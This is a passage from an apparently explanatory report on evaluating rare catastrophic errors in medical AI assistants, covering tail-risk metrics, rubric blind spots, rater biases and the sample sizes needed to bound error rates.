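Comparisons between two answers record even less about severity, because people choose the better answer without indicating how much better it is. Under the formula usually used for reward models, the gap between two answers' scores depends only on the share of people who prefer one of them. If 99% prefer a correct dose to a lethal one, the gap is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. The gap is the same if 99% prefer a neatly written answer to the same answer full of typing errors. A majority of 99.99% would double the gap to about 9.2, whether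 the worse answer was lethal or only badly typed.

Safe RLHF is a training method that scores harm separately from helpfulness. People compare answers for helpfulness to train a reward model, and again for harmfulness to train a cost model. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Separate scores prevent a helpful tone from masking a dangerous dose, as it could in a single combined score. But a limit on the average cost guarantees nothing about the worst answers, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. The cost model's scores are also only loosely related to severity, because it learns from comparisons.

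### Whether averaging itself is at fault

A defender of averages could object that the problem lies in how people value harm. Standard decision theory ranks options by expected value, an average of outcomes weighted by probability, which fully counts a rare disaster if the disaster is valued correctly. If a catastrophic answer loses 100,000 points instead of 3.5, a rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the average by 10 points, which would be easy to notice.

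The objection is right about the true average, but developers see only the average of a sample. Even when harm is scored at a realistic value instead of being capped by the rating scale, a sample of 1,000 ratings usually contains no catastrophic answer, so its average stays near 4.5. If it does contain one, the average falls by about 100 points. The true drop is 10 points, so the estimate is far off in either case.

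People also disagree about how many points to deduct for a catastrophic answer, but a rough figure is enough for many decisions. The friendlier version scores 0.1 points higher per answer than the original assistant, but gives 900 more catastrophic answers per million. The gain and the loss are equal if raters deduct about 111 points for each catastrophic answer. Anyone who would deduct more should prefer the original, whether they would deduct 1,000 points or 10 million. Raters cannot record any of these deductions on the 1 to 5 scale, where scores differ by at most 4 points.

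### Severity weights and separate counts

One way to apply a realistic value is to calculate the severity-weighted expected harm. Experts sort errors into classes and give each class a weight:

expected harm per answer = Σ (rate of errors in class *c*) × (weight of class *c*)

Suppose a minor error has a weight of 1 and a catastrophic one has a weight of 10,000. The original assistant makes minor errors in 2% of its answers and catastrophic errors in 0.01%. The friendlier version makes minor errors in 1% and catastrophic errors in 0.1%. Counting every error equally gives total rates of 2.01% and 1.1%, which makes the friendlier version look almost twice as safe. With the weights, the expected harm per answer is 1.02 for the original (0.02 + 1) and 10.01 for the friendlier version (0.01 + 10).

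In *Beyond Accuracy*, Doshi (2026) also objects to treating all medical errors as equally severe, and proposes a score that a simple program can calculate. The program looks for risky phrases, such as instructions to change a dose or not to see a doctor, adds up their weights, and divides the total by a number that grows with the answer's length. Phi-3-mini, a small model, had an average score of 0.36, but a tenth of its answers scored about 0.98 or higher.

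The program does not check whether the advice is right, so a correct instruction to go to an emergency department also raises the score. The score is also adjusted for length. If the formula uses natural logarithms, the same lethal instruction scores about a third less in a 500-token answer than in a 50-token one, although it is just as dangerous to follow.

Developers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the number of catastrophic answers separately, next to the average, so that no improvement in the average can offset it. NOHARM's share of cases with potential for severe harm is one such measure. Wang and colleagues also grade answers as either safe or unsafe on eight kinds of strictly forbidden advice, such as recommending codeine for children, but they then include the results in a weighted average.

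In a test of 1,000 answers, the friendlier assistant has a 63% chance of giving at least one catastrophic answer, compared with about 10% for the original. Counting catastrophic answers can therefore alert the developer to a problem in the version with the higher average score, but a count of zero may mean only that the test was too small. OpenAI had physicians review 3,500 responses, some by models and some by other physicians. They found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in GPT-5.5 Instant's responses than in those of older models or physicians. Counting specific failures is more useful than a single overall score because it identifies what went wrong. But even a sample of 3,500 responses from the original medication assistant would have about a 70% chance of containing no catastrophic errors.

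### The worst of several answers

A worst-of-*k* score measures how bad a model's worst answer is likely to be when people ask the same question repeatedly. The tester collects several answers to each question, takes the lowest score among *k* of them, and averages these lowest scores over all questions. If nine of ten answers to a question score 0.9 and one scores 0, the average is 0.81. The expected worst score is 0.45 for five of those answers drawn at random, because the bad answer is among them half the time, and 0 for all ten.

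HealthBench includes such a measure, called worst-at-k, and Wang and colleagues applied it to 60 of their cases, with each model answering every case ten times. MedGPT, a medical model from Medlinker, where several of the researchers work, scored best. Its score still fell by about a third when *k* reached 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 for values of *k* up to 3, but only about 0.4 at 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their scores. DeepSeek-R1 also graded all the answers, including its own.

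More recently, *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) reported that every model's worst-of-*k* score fell as *k* rose from 1 to 10. An additional answer can never raise the minimum, so the fall alone is not evidence of unreliability. The differences between tasks are more informative, with scores falling least on multiple-choice questions and most in conversations with several turns, where a model can fail to ask for something or lose track of what the patient said.

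Ten answers are enough to reveal common errors, but not rare ones. If the assistant recommends a tenfold dose of paracetamol once in 2,000 answers, a sample of ten has a 0.5% chance of including that error. An even chance would require a sample of about 1,400 answers.

A worst-of-k score also adds nothing when a model always fails on the same question, because one answer would reveal the error as well as ten. If the test doesn't include a question about combining tranylcypromine with a cough syrup, it can't expose the assistant's dangerous answer to that question, however large *k* is.

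### The average of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for the rewards a model's answers receive. A developer chooses a fraction α, such as 1%. The value at risk is the reward that separates the worst α of answers from the rest, and CVaR is the average reward of the answers at or below it. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

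The same calculation works for harm. Suppose a catastrophic answer has a harm of 1 and every other answer has a harm of 0. CVaR is then the share of the worst answers that are catastrophic, which equals the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1.

| Fraction of answers averaged (α) | CVaR of harm, original assistant | CVaR of harm, friendlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
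| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 |

CVaR makes rare harm much more visible, but α can also be too small. The worst 0.01% of answers are all catastrophic for both versions, so the two versions look equally dangerous at α = 0.01%, even though one gives ten times as many catastrophic answers. A developer therefore has to look at several values of α, or report the error rate as well.

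Estimating CVaR also requires examples from the tail. The worst 1% of 1,000 ratings is ten ratings, and usually none of the original assistant's ten would be for a catastrophic answer. A developer would need 10,000 ratings for the worst 0.01% to include a single answer.

### Training models to avoid their worst answers

Several research groups have trained models using measures that emphasize a model's worst answers. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that an earlier method had trained on different fractions of their worst answers. Over the worst 20% of answers, the version trained on its worst 10% had an average safety score of 8.48, while the version trained on its worst 90% scored 5.57. The first version also scored higher over the worst 80% of answers, at 9.14 compared with 8.74, so focusing on the worst 10% did not reduce the broader average.

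In another task, the models had to write positive film reviews. Training on the worst 10% gave better results over the worst 20% of reviews (0.66 against 0.29) but worse results over the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89), although these results varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues' method trains a single model whose caution users can adjust, and it performed about as well as separate models trained for each level of caution.

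These tails are much wider than the 1 in 10,000 that matters for the medication assistant. The worst 10% contains a thousand times as many answers. The method also finds the worst answers to each question separately and averages over questions, so a question that always gets a catastrophic answer receives no extra weight.

Chittepu and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training that limits the whole distribution of costs, or harm scores, using a model with 3 billion parameters. One version of this training gave all the weight to the most harmful answers, as conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. According to the cost model, 97% of that version's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its most harmful answers had lower costs. According to the reward model, it was also less helpful than Safe RLHF.

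The cost model that scored safety had also guided training, which may have inflated the results. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to a separate set of harmful requests, it rated the tail-sensitive version better 28.6% of the time, Safe RLHF better 24.9% of the time, and the rest as ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Montero and colleagues addressed the averaging of criteria within an answer. They replaced the average with a soft minimum, which gives the lowest scores the most weight:

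score = −(1/*k*) × ln(average of e^(−*k* × *Z*))

Here *Z* is an answer's score on one criterion relative to other answers to the same question, and a larger *k* puts more weight on the weakest criterion. Suppose one answer scores 1 on three criteria and −3 on a fourth, while another scores 0 on all four. Both average 0, but with *k* = 2 the soft minimum is about −2.3 for the uneven answer and 0 for the balanced one, so training favours the balanced answer.

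With a 14-billion-parameter model, the soft minimum reached 0.254 on HealthBench, compared with 0.207 for averaging the criteria. However, a simpler method, in which the grader gives each answer one overall score, reached 0.242. The soft minimum's clearest advantage was that the model lost much less of its ability as training continued. HealthBench scores are themselves averages, so they cannot show whether rare catastrophic answers became less frequent. The soft minimum also emphasises the criterion with the lowest relative score, which may be trivial or unreliably graded.

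Training can also miss rare errors. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it during training. If an error occurs once in 2,000 answers to the paracetamol question, a sample of 16 answers, the number Montero and colleagues used, has a 0.8% chance of including it. As the model improves, it makes the error less often, so training has fewer chances to correct it directly. Training can still reduce the error indirectly by making good answers more likely or by correcting similar mistakes.

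Zhao and colleagues' solution is to train a second model to produce answers that the reward model scores poorly, and then make the main model less likely to give them. They first tested this on DistilGPT2, a small model that had to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

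The method takes about twice as much computation per training step, and a medical answer has far more possible endings than a two-token phrase. It also depends on the reward model to identify bad answers. If the reward model gives a high score to a reply that recommends ten times the correct dose, training won't steer the second model toward finding that reply.

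## Why raters and automated graders miss individual severe errors

The calculations so far assume that raters recognise every catastrophic answer they read. In practice, a rater can give full marks to an answer that recommends a lethal dose, sometimes because no rubric item covers the error. Raters are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. They know little about the person who asked, and they disagree about what counts as an error. Automated graders can miss many of the same errors because they use the same rubrics and developers usually check them against human raters' judgements.

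### Errors outside the rubric

Suppose every item on the paracetamol rubric concerns paracetamol. The medication assistant gives the correct dose, the daily maximum and advice on when to call a doctor, then adds that the parent can also give ibuprofen. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, the ibuprofen dose for a 12-kilogram child is 120 milligrams, but the assistant says 1,200. A grader who applies the rubric accurately gives this answer full marks because no item covers ibuprofen.

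In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss errors like this. They took questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which is built from clinical cases posted online. OpenAI's o3 answered each question, and a second model inserted one error into the answer while leaving the rest almost unchanged. For a wrong dose, it could replace only about six tokens. A third model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally. An automated grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the test's own rubric.

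The researchers used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses, invented evidence, drugs the patient should not take, and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs of answers from HealthBench, with two people reviewing each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin for a child with an ear infection. Giving a child aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare condition that damages the brain and liver.

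Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = (share of pairs in which the original scores higher) + ½ × (share of pairs with equal scores)

A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 means the scores separate the two answers no better than chance.

| Test | Original scored higher | Equal scores | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
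|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three tests. HealthBench Professional had the most ties, probably in part because its rubrics average only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

The HealthBench rubrics were best at detecting advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care, with a paired AUROC of 0.846. For wrong doses it was 0.541, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet every reviewer who examined a wrong dose said it could change the patient's treatment. The rubrics did worse on wrong doses mainly because a physician writing a rubric can foresee that a patient with chest pain needs urgent care, but can't foresee every drug and number an answer might mention.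 No question-specific criterion dealt with the altered content in 72% of the answers with a wrong dose, compared with only 24% of the answers that wrongly advised waiting.

Longer rubrics did not solve this problem. They produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria were often unrelated to the inserted error, so they favoured the altered answer almost as often as the original. Even a relevant criterion helps only if the grader applies it correctly, and averaging all the criteria may still hide the failure.

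A more capable grader can partly make up for a vague rubric. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues had models grade 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. With general criteria such as medical accuracy, GPT-4.1 reached a paired AUROC of 0.794 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B reached 0.583. With detailed criteria that named the relevant facts, they reached 0.826 and 0.785. On HealthBench, however, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the paired AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.656. That comparison used errors that a different model had inserted.

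### Looking for errors beyond the rubric

One remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. When Farrow and colleagues did this, the grader detected 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the new criteria described exactly the kinds of error the researchers had inserted, and a developer could not write such criteria for unforeseen errors. The grader also often flagged genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

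Another remedy is to check an answer's claims against outside sources. The researchers used a program that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and judges whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The program selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. It did especially well on wrong doses.

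However, the program also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. If it flagged the medication assistant's answers at the same rate, experts would have more than half a million flagged answers to read every week.

Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. A model that gets a dose wrong may repeat the error throughout the answer, whereas an inserted dose may contradict a later sentence. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that rubrics can miss dangerous errors, but it does not show what share of a real assistant's catastrophic answers they miss.

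### How rarity makes people miss more

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

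There are two main explanations for why people miss rare errors. People who expect to find nothing may stop searching sooner, and they may want stronger evidence before they report an error. A pharmacist who has just read 500 sound answers might dismiss a slightly odd dose that she would have looked up if half the answers had been wrong.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices, so expertise may offer little protection.

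The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and very few went below 1%, so they provide little evidence of how much worse people perform when the prevalence is 1 in 10,000.

If people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, urging them to be more careful should reduce misses but increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues found this when they asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they also reported more that were not there.

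### When a majority vote makes matters worse

Developers often ask several people to rate each answer and use the majority's verdict. This works well if each rater usually recognises an error and the raters make different mistakes. If each of three raters independently detects an error with probability *p*, the chance that at least two detect it is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three raters each miss 30% of errors, a majority vote misses about 22%. But if each misses more than half, a majority vote misses more errors than a single rater would.

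Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, when they reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. The formula predicts that a majority of three would miss 51.6%, and the actual majorities also did worse as the number of votes rose from one to seven.

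A developer could instead send an answer for further review if any rater flags it. If three raters each missed 51.1% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error 13% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because people tend to overlook the same things. This rule would also send every rater's false alarms to review.

Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app on which users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One in five of the images they had to label showed a cancerous cell. The app mixed in other images with known answers and told participants immediately whether they had labelled those correctly. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others estimated the probability that a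 cell was cancerous.

When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. Balanced feedback reduced these misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities helped when the researchers combined nine people's judgements, because averaging probabilities preserves doubts that are lost in a yes-or-no vote.

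The largest improvement came from recalibration, which adjusts people's probability estimates to match how often they turn out to be right. The researchers used this formula, in which *p* is the original estimate and *f* is the adjusted one:

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes about 76%. A correction this large was sometimes necessary. In one set of labels, the group gave some cells a 29% to 43% chance of being cancerous, and about three quarters of those cells were cancerous.

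Recalibrating each person separately backfired when only 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells. Individuals then missed about 60% of cancerous cells, perhaps because each person had labelled too few known images for a reliable correction. But when the researchers also recalibrated the group averages, the groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy ones. Image classifiers trained on these labels also missed fewer cancerous cells than those trained on the other labels from the same feedback condition. Better human labels could therefore improve automated graders that learn from them.

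### From images to written advice

To use either method, a developer of a medication assistant would need a supply of answers known to be catastrophic. Real ones are too rare, but experts could insert errors into ordinary answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, and mix the altered answers into the raters' work. Airports do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

Inserted errors may mainly help raters find more of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students who searched for a rare letter T among many Ls found more of them when the researchers added extra Ts and pointed them out afterwards. In a later experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the additions helped more with whichever letter the researchers added more often. If a developer inserts only doses that are ten times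 too high, raters may become better at checking decimal points but no better at noticing dangerous drug combinations.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to reading advice. A rater who checks a dose has to remember or look up the correct one, whereas someone searching for a T knows what it looks like. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was much larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. They also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and counted more borderline items as targets when clear examples became rare. Raters of medical advice seldom learn whether each judgement was correct, so some may become too suspicious instead of too trusting.

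However, the students who missed half of the cancerous cells received no feedback during the main task either. The researchers only told them before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous. Raters who believe that a well-known assistant almost never gives lethal advice may have a similar expectation. We can therefore reasonably expect them to miss more errors when errors are rare, but a developer cannot estimate how many more from the experiments with images.

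### Missing histories and unseen outcomes

Even a perfectly attentive rater cannot recognise a danger that depends on an unmentioned fact, such as kidney disease that makes a standard dose of ibuprofen unsafe. In their clinical review, Farrow and colleagues asked reviewers only whether an error could change diagnosis or treatment, because harm is hard to judge without a full patient history.

Missing information also makes physicians' ratings less consistent, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The paper analysed physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a particular criterion. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked relevant information, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the question was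 clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4% of cases.

Missing information explains only a small part of the disagreement between raters, who may imagine different patients. A physician who imagines a healthy 30-year-old may approve the ibuprofen, while another who imagines a frail 80-year-old may object. Two raters who imagine the same healthy patient can also agree and both be wrong.

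Giving raters the patient's medical record would help them recognise harm, but it would also change what they are judging. If the assistant never had the record, its answer may have been reasonable even though it was dangerous for that patient. A developer can ask raters to judge separately whether the answer was reasonable given the question and whether following it would have harmed the patient. The first judgement can help improve the assistant's answers, and the second is a closer measure of actual harm.

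Raters also rarely learn what happened after someone followed the advice. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lowered their ratings once they learned how their purchases had turned out. A physician who prescribes a drug may see the patient return with side effects, but a physician who rates a chatbot's answer usually moves on to the next one. If she wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, she can approve the combination hundreds of times without discovering her mistake. Inserted errors can provide some of the missing feedback, but only on dangers that the people who insert them already know about.

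### Disagreement among physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. In 22.5% of these combinations, physicians disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the details of individual cases, from how particular physicians responded to them, or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the cause. No medical specialty differed clearly from another.

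Some of the disagreement may arise because the same physician might judge the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this because no physician in the dataset judged a case twice. In a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Most cases had only two raters, so when they disagreed there was no majority. A developer who counts an error only when both agree will discard some real ones. NOHARM requires all three physicians to agree, which makes the severe errors it reports more credible but can exclude a danger that only one of them knew about.

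Disagreement among raters also limits how well anyone can test an automated grader. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another. This is useful evidence that it can apply ordinary criteria, but very little evidence about whether it catches catastrophic errors. At the medication assistant's error rate, a grader that never flagged a catastrophic answer would still agree with a perfect rater on 99.99% of answers.

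Physicians probably agree more about obvious dangers than about the typical HealthBench criterion. In Farrow and colleagues' clinical review, the two reviewers agreed on all nine pairs with a wrong dose. However, they saw the original and altered answers together, with the changed words highlighted. Their agreement is evidence that clinicians recognise a dangerous dose when someone points it out, but not that they would notice it in a long answer.

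### High confidence in flawed work

People who miss an error often feel sure they checked the work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request, to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

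They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 attempts. In 34 of those 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed. Participants also fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These counts are small, but they fit the idea that people become less watchful after seeing correct work.

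The participants were programmers, not physicians, and hidden defects were common, appearing in a third of the tasks. But the programmers had an advantage over raters of medical advice, because they could run the code and see what it did. An answer that meets every item on a rubric may reassure a physician much as the passed checks reassured the programmers.

Time spent and self-reported thoroughness distinguished attempts that fixed the hidden defect from those that did not better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though fixing a defect itself takes time. They also rated their checking of the agent's work as more thorough when they fixed the defect, averaging 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.49. Developers choosing which approved answers a second expert should read may therefore learn more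 from how carefully the first rater checked them than from how confident that rater felt.

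## How many answers must be checked

Even experts who never miss an error must read a very large sample to learn much about one that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Suppose they draw *n* answers at random from the medication assistant's traffic, and the error rate is *p*. The chance that the whole sample is free of catastrophic errors is then:

P(no errors in *n* answers) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula holds even if some questions are much riskier than others, as long as the experts draw every question independently from the full traffic. With a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000, the experts would find one catastrophic answer on average, but the probability that they would find none is 0.37.

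### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting the chance of an error-free sample to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3. So if experts find no errors in *n* answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

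A sample of 1,000 answers with no catastrophic errors therefore gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of such errors. At the medication assistant's volume, that would allow 3,000 catastrophic answers a week, 30 times the true number. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the experts must check 30,000 answers and find no catastrophic errors.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with this few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known before the test.

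A developer can also defeat the rule by testing new versions until one passes. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of giving 30,000 answers without an error. If the developer tests 14 versions with that same error rate, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

Requiring zero errors also fails many good assistants. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would fail the test of 30,000 answers 26% of the time. The developer can instead decide in advance to allow one error. The test then needs about 47,000 answers to support the same bound, but the better assistant fails it only 8% of the time.

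### Four different tasks

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that observing a software failure that affects one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs, and estimating its rate precisely may take many more. For the medication assistant, four tasks require samples of very different sizes.

If the rate of catastrophic answers, *p*, is 1 in 10,000, the experts must check about 3/*p*, or 30,000, answers to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding one proves that the assistant can make the error, but gives little information about how often it does.

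**Ruling out a higher rate.** Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 2 in 10,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, checking about 97,000 answers gives the developer roughly an 80% chance of showing this. The experts would find about ten errors on average, and the test would still succeed if they found up to 12.

**Estimating the rate.** The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself, is about 1/√(*n* × *p*), where *n* × *p* is the expected number of errors in the sample. A relative standard error of 20% requires 25 expected errors, which takes 250,000 answers if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Even then, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 errors per 10,000 answers. The number of answers needed rises quickly with greater precision. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines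 Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes 10 million runs.

**Telling two assistants apart.** Suppose a new version halves the error rate, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 1 in 10,000 and *p*₂ = 1 in 20,000, this comes to about 470,000 answers per version. The experts would expect to find about 47 errors in the first set and 24 in the second.

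All four numbers grow in proportion as errors become rarer. The last column below assumes that an expert spends ten minutes on each answer.

| Error rate | See one error (95% chance) | Rule out twice the rate | Estimate the rate to within 20% | Tell it from half the rate, per system | Expert hours to see one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 970 | 2,500 | 4,700 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,700 | 25,000 | 47,000 | 500 |
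| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 97,000 | 250,000 | 470,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 970,000 | 2.5 million | 4.7 million | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 9.7 million | 25 million | 47 million | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 97 million | 250 million | 470 million | 5 million |

At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, seeing one error takes 30,000 answers and 5,000 expert hours, a week's work for 125 people. A large company can afford that, and OpenAI's physicians have reviewed far more than 30,000 responses. But the result applies only to the version tested, which the developer may replace within months. Comparing two versions takes 940,000 answers and about 157,000 hours, or 78 years of full-time work for one person. At 1 in 10 million, even seeing one error would mean reading everything the medication assistant writes for 30 weeks.

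### When raters miss errors

These numbers hold only if the experts recognise every catastrophic answer. If their sensitivity is *s*, they see errors at a rate of *p* × *s*, and the upper bound from a clean sample becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). Experts who catch half of the errors need 60,000 answers and 10,000 hours to reach the same upper bound that perfect experts reach with 30,000 answers.

The developer rarely knows *s*, because raters miss errors for many reasons, including gaps in the rubric and the rarity of errors. Inserting known errors into the sample gives an estimate, but sensitivity varies by type of error. For a drug interaction that the experts have never heard of, *s* is zero, so they will miss the error however many answers they check.

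A stricter definition of an error can make a test more informative, because raters flag more answers. If they flag every answer that omits a maximum dose, for example, they may find hundreds of cases in a few thousand answers. The developer then has a good estimate of how common the omission is, but still has to show how it relates to lethal advice.

### Near-duplicate questions

Test questions are seldom as varied as real ones. A developer may write 3,000 questions and have a language model reword each in ten ways. If the assistant gets one version right, it will probably get the others right too, so the 30,000 answers provide less information than answers to 30,000 separately written questions would.

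Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of questions in a family of similar ones. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all the questions in a family succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

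Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that even a weak correlation between answers in the same question family reduces the number of independent answers a sample is worth. If ρ is 0.1 and each family has ten questions, the design effect is 1.9, so 30,000 answers are worth about 15,800 independent ones. With 25 questions per family, the design effect is 3.4, and the same 30,000 answers are worth about 8,800. If raters also catch only half of the errors, a developer with ten questions per family needs about 114,000 answers to match 30,000 independent answers checked by raters who catch every error.

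This correction is a rule of thumb, as Kaur acknowledges, because it applies a formula for the variance of an estimate to the chance of a clean sample. A more careful analysis models the variation between families directly. With either method, a clean sample is less reassuring when the questions are similar, because it is more likely at the same error rate.

### Why repeating a question does not replace a new one

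Asking the same question many times is the extreme case of near-duplication. The same formula applies, with *m* as the number of times the tester asks each question. In the earlier hypothetical, ρ is 0 for the assistant with the same risk on every question and 1 for the assistant that always fails on certain questions.

Suppose a tester asks 300 questions 100 times each, 30,000 answers in all. If every answer has the same 1-in-10,000 risk of error, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, just as with 30,000 different questions. But if one question in 10,000 always produces an error and the rest never do, the tester has only a 3% chance of including such a question, and repeating the questions doesn't raise that chance.

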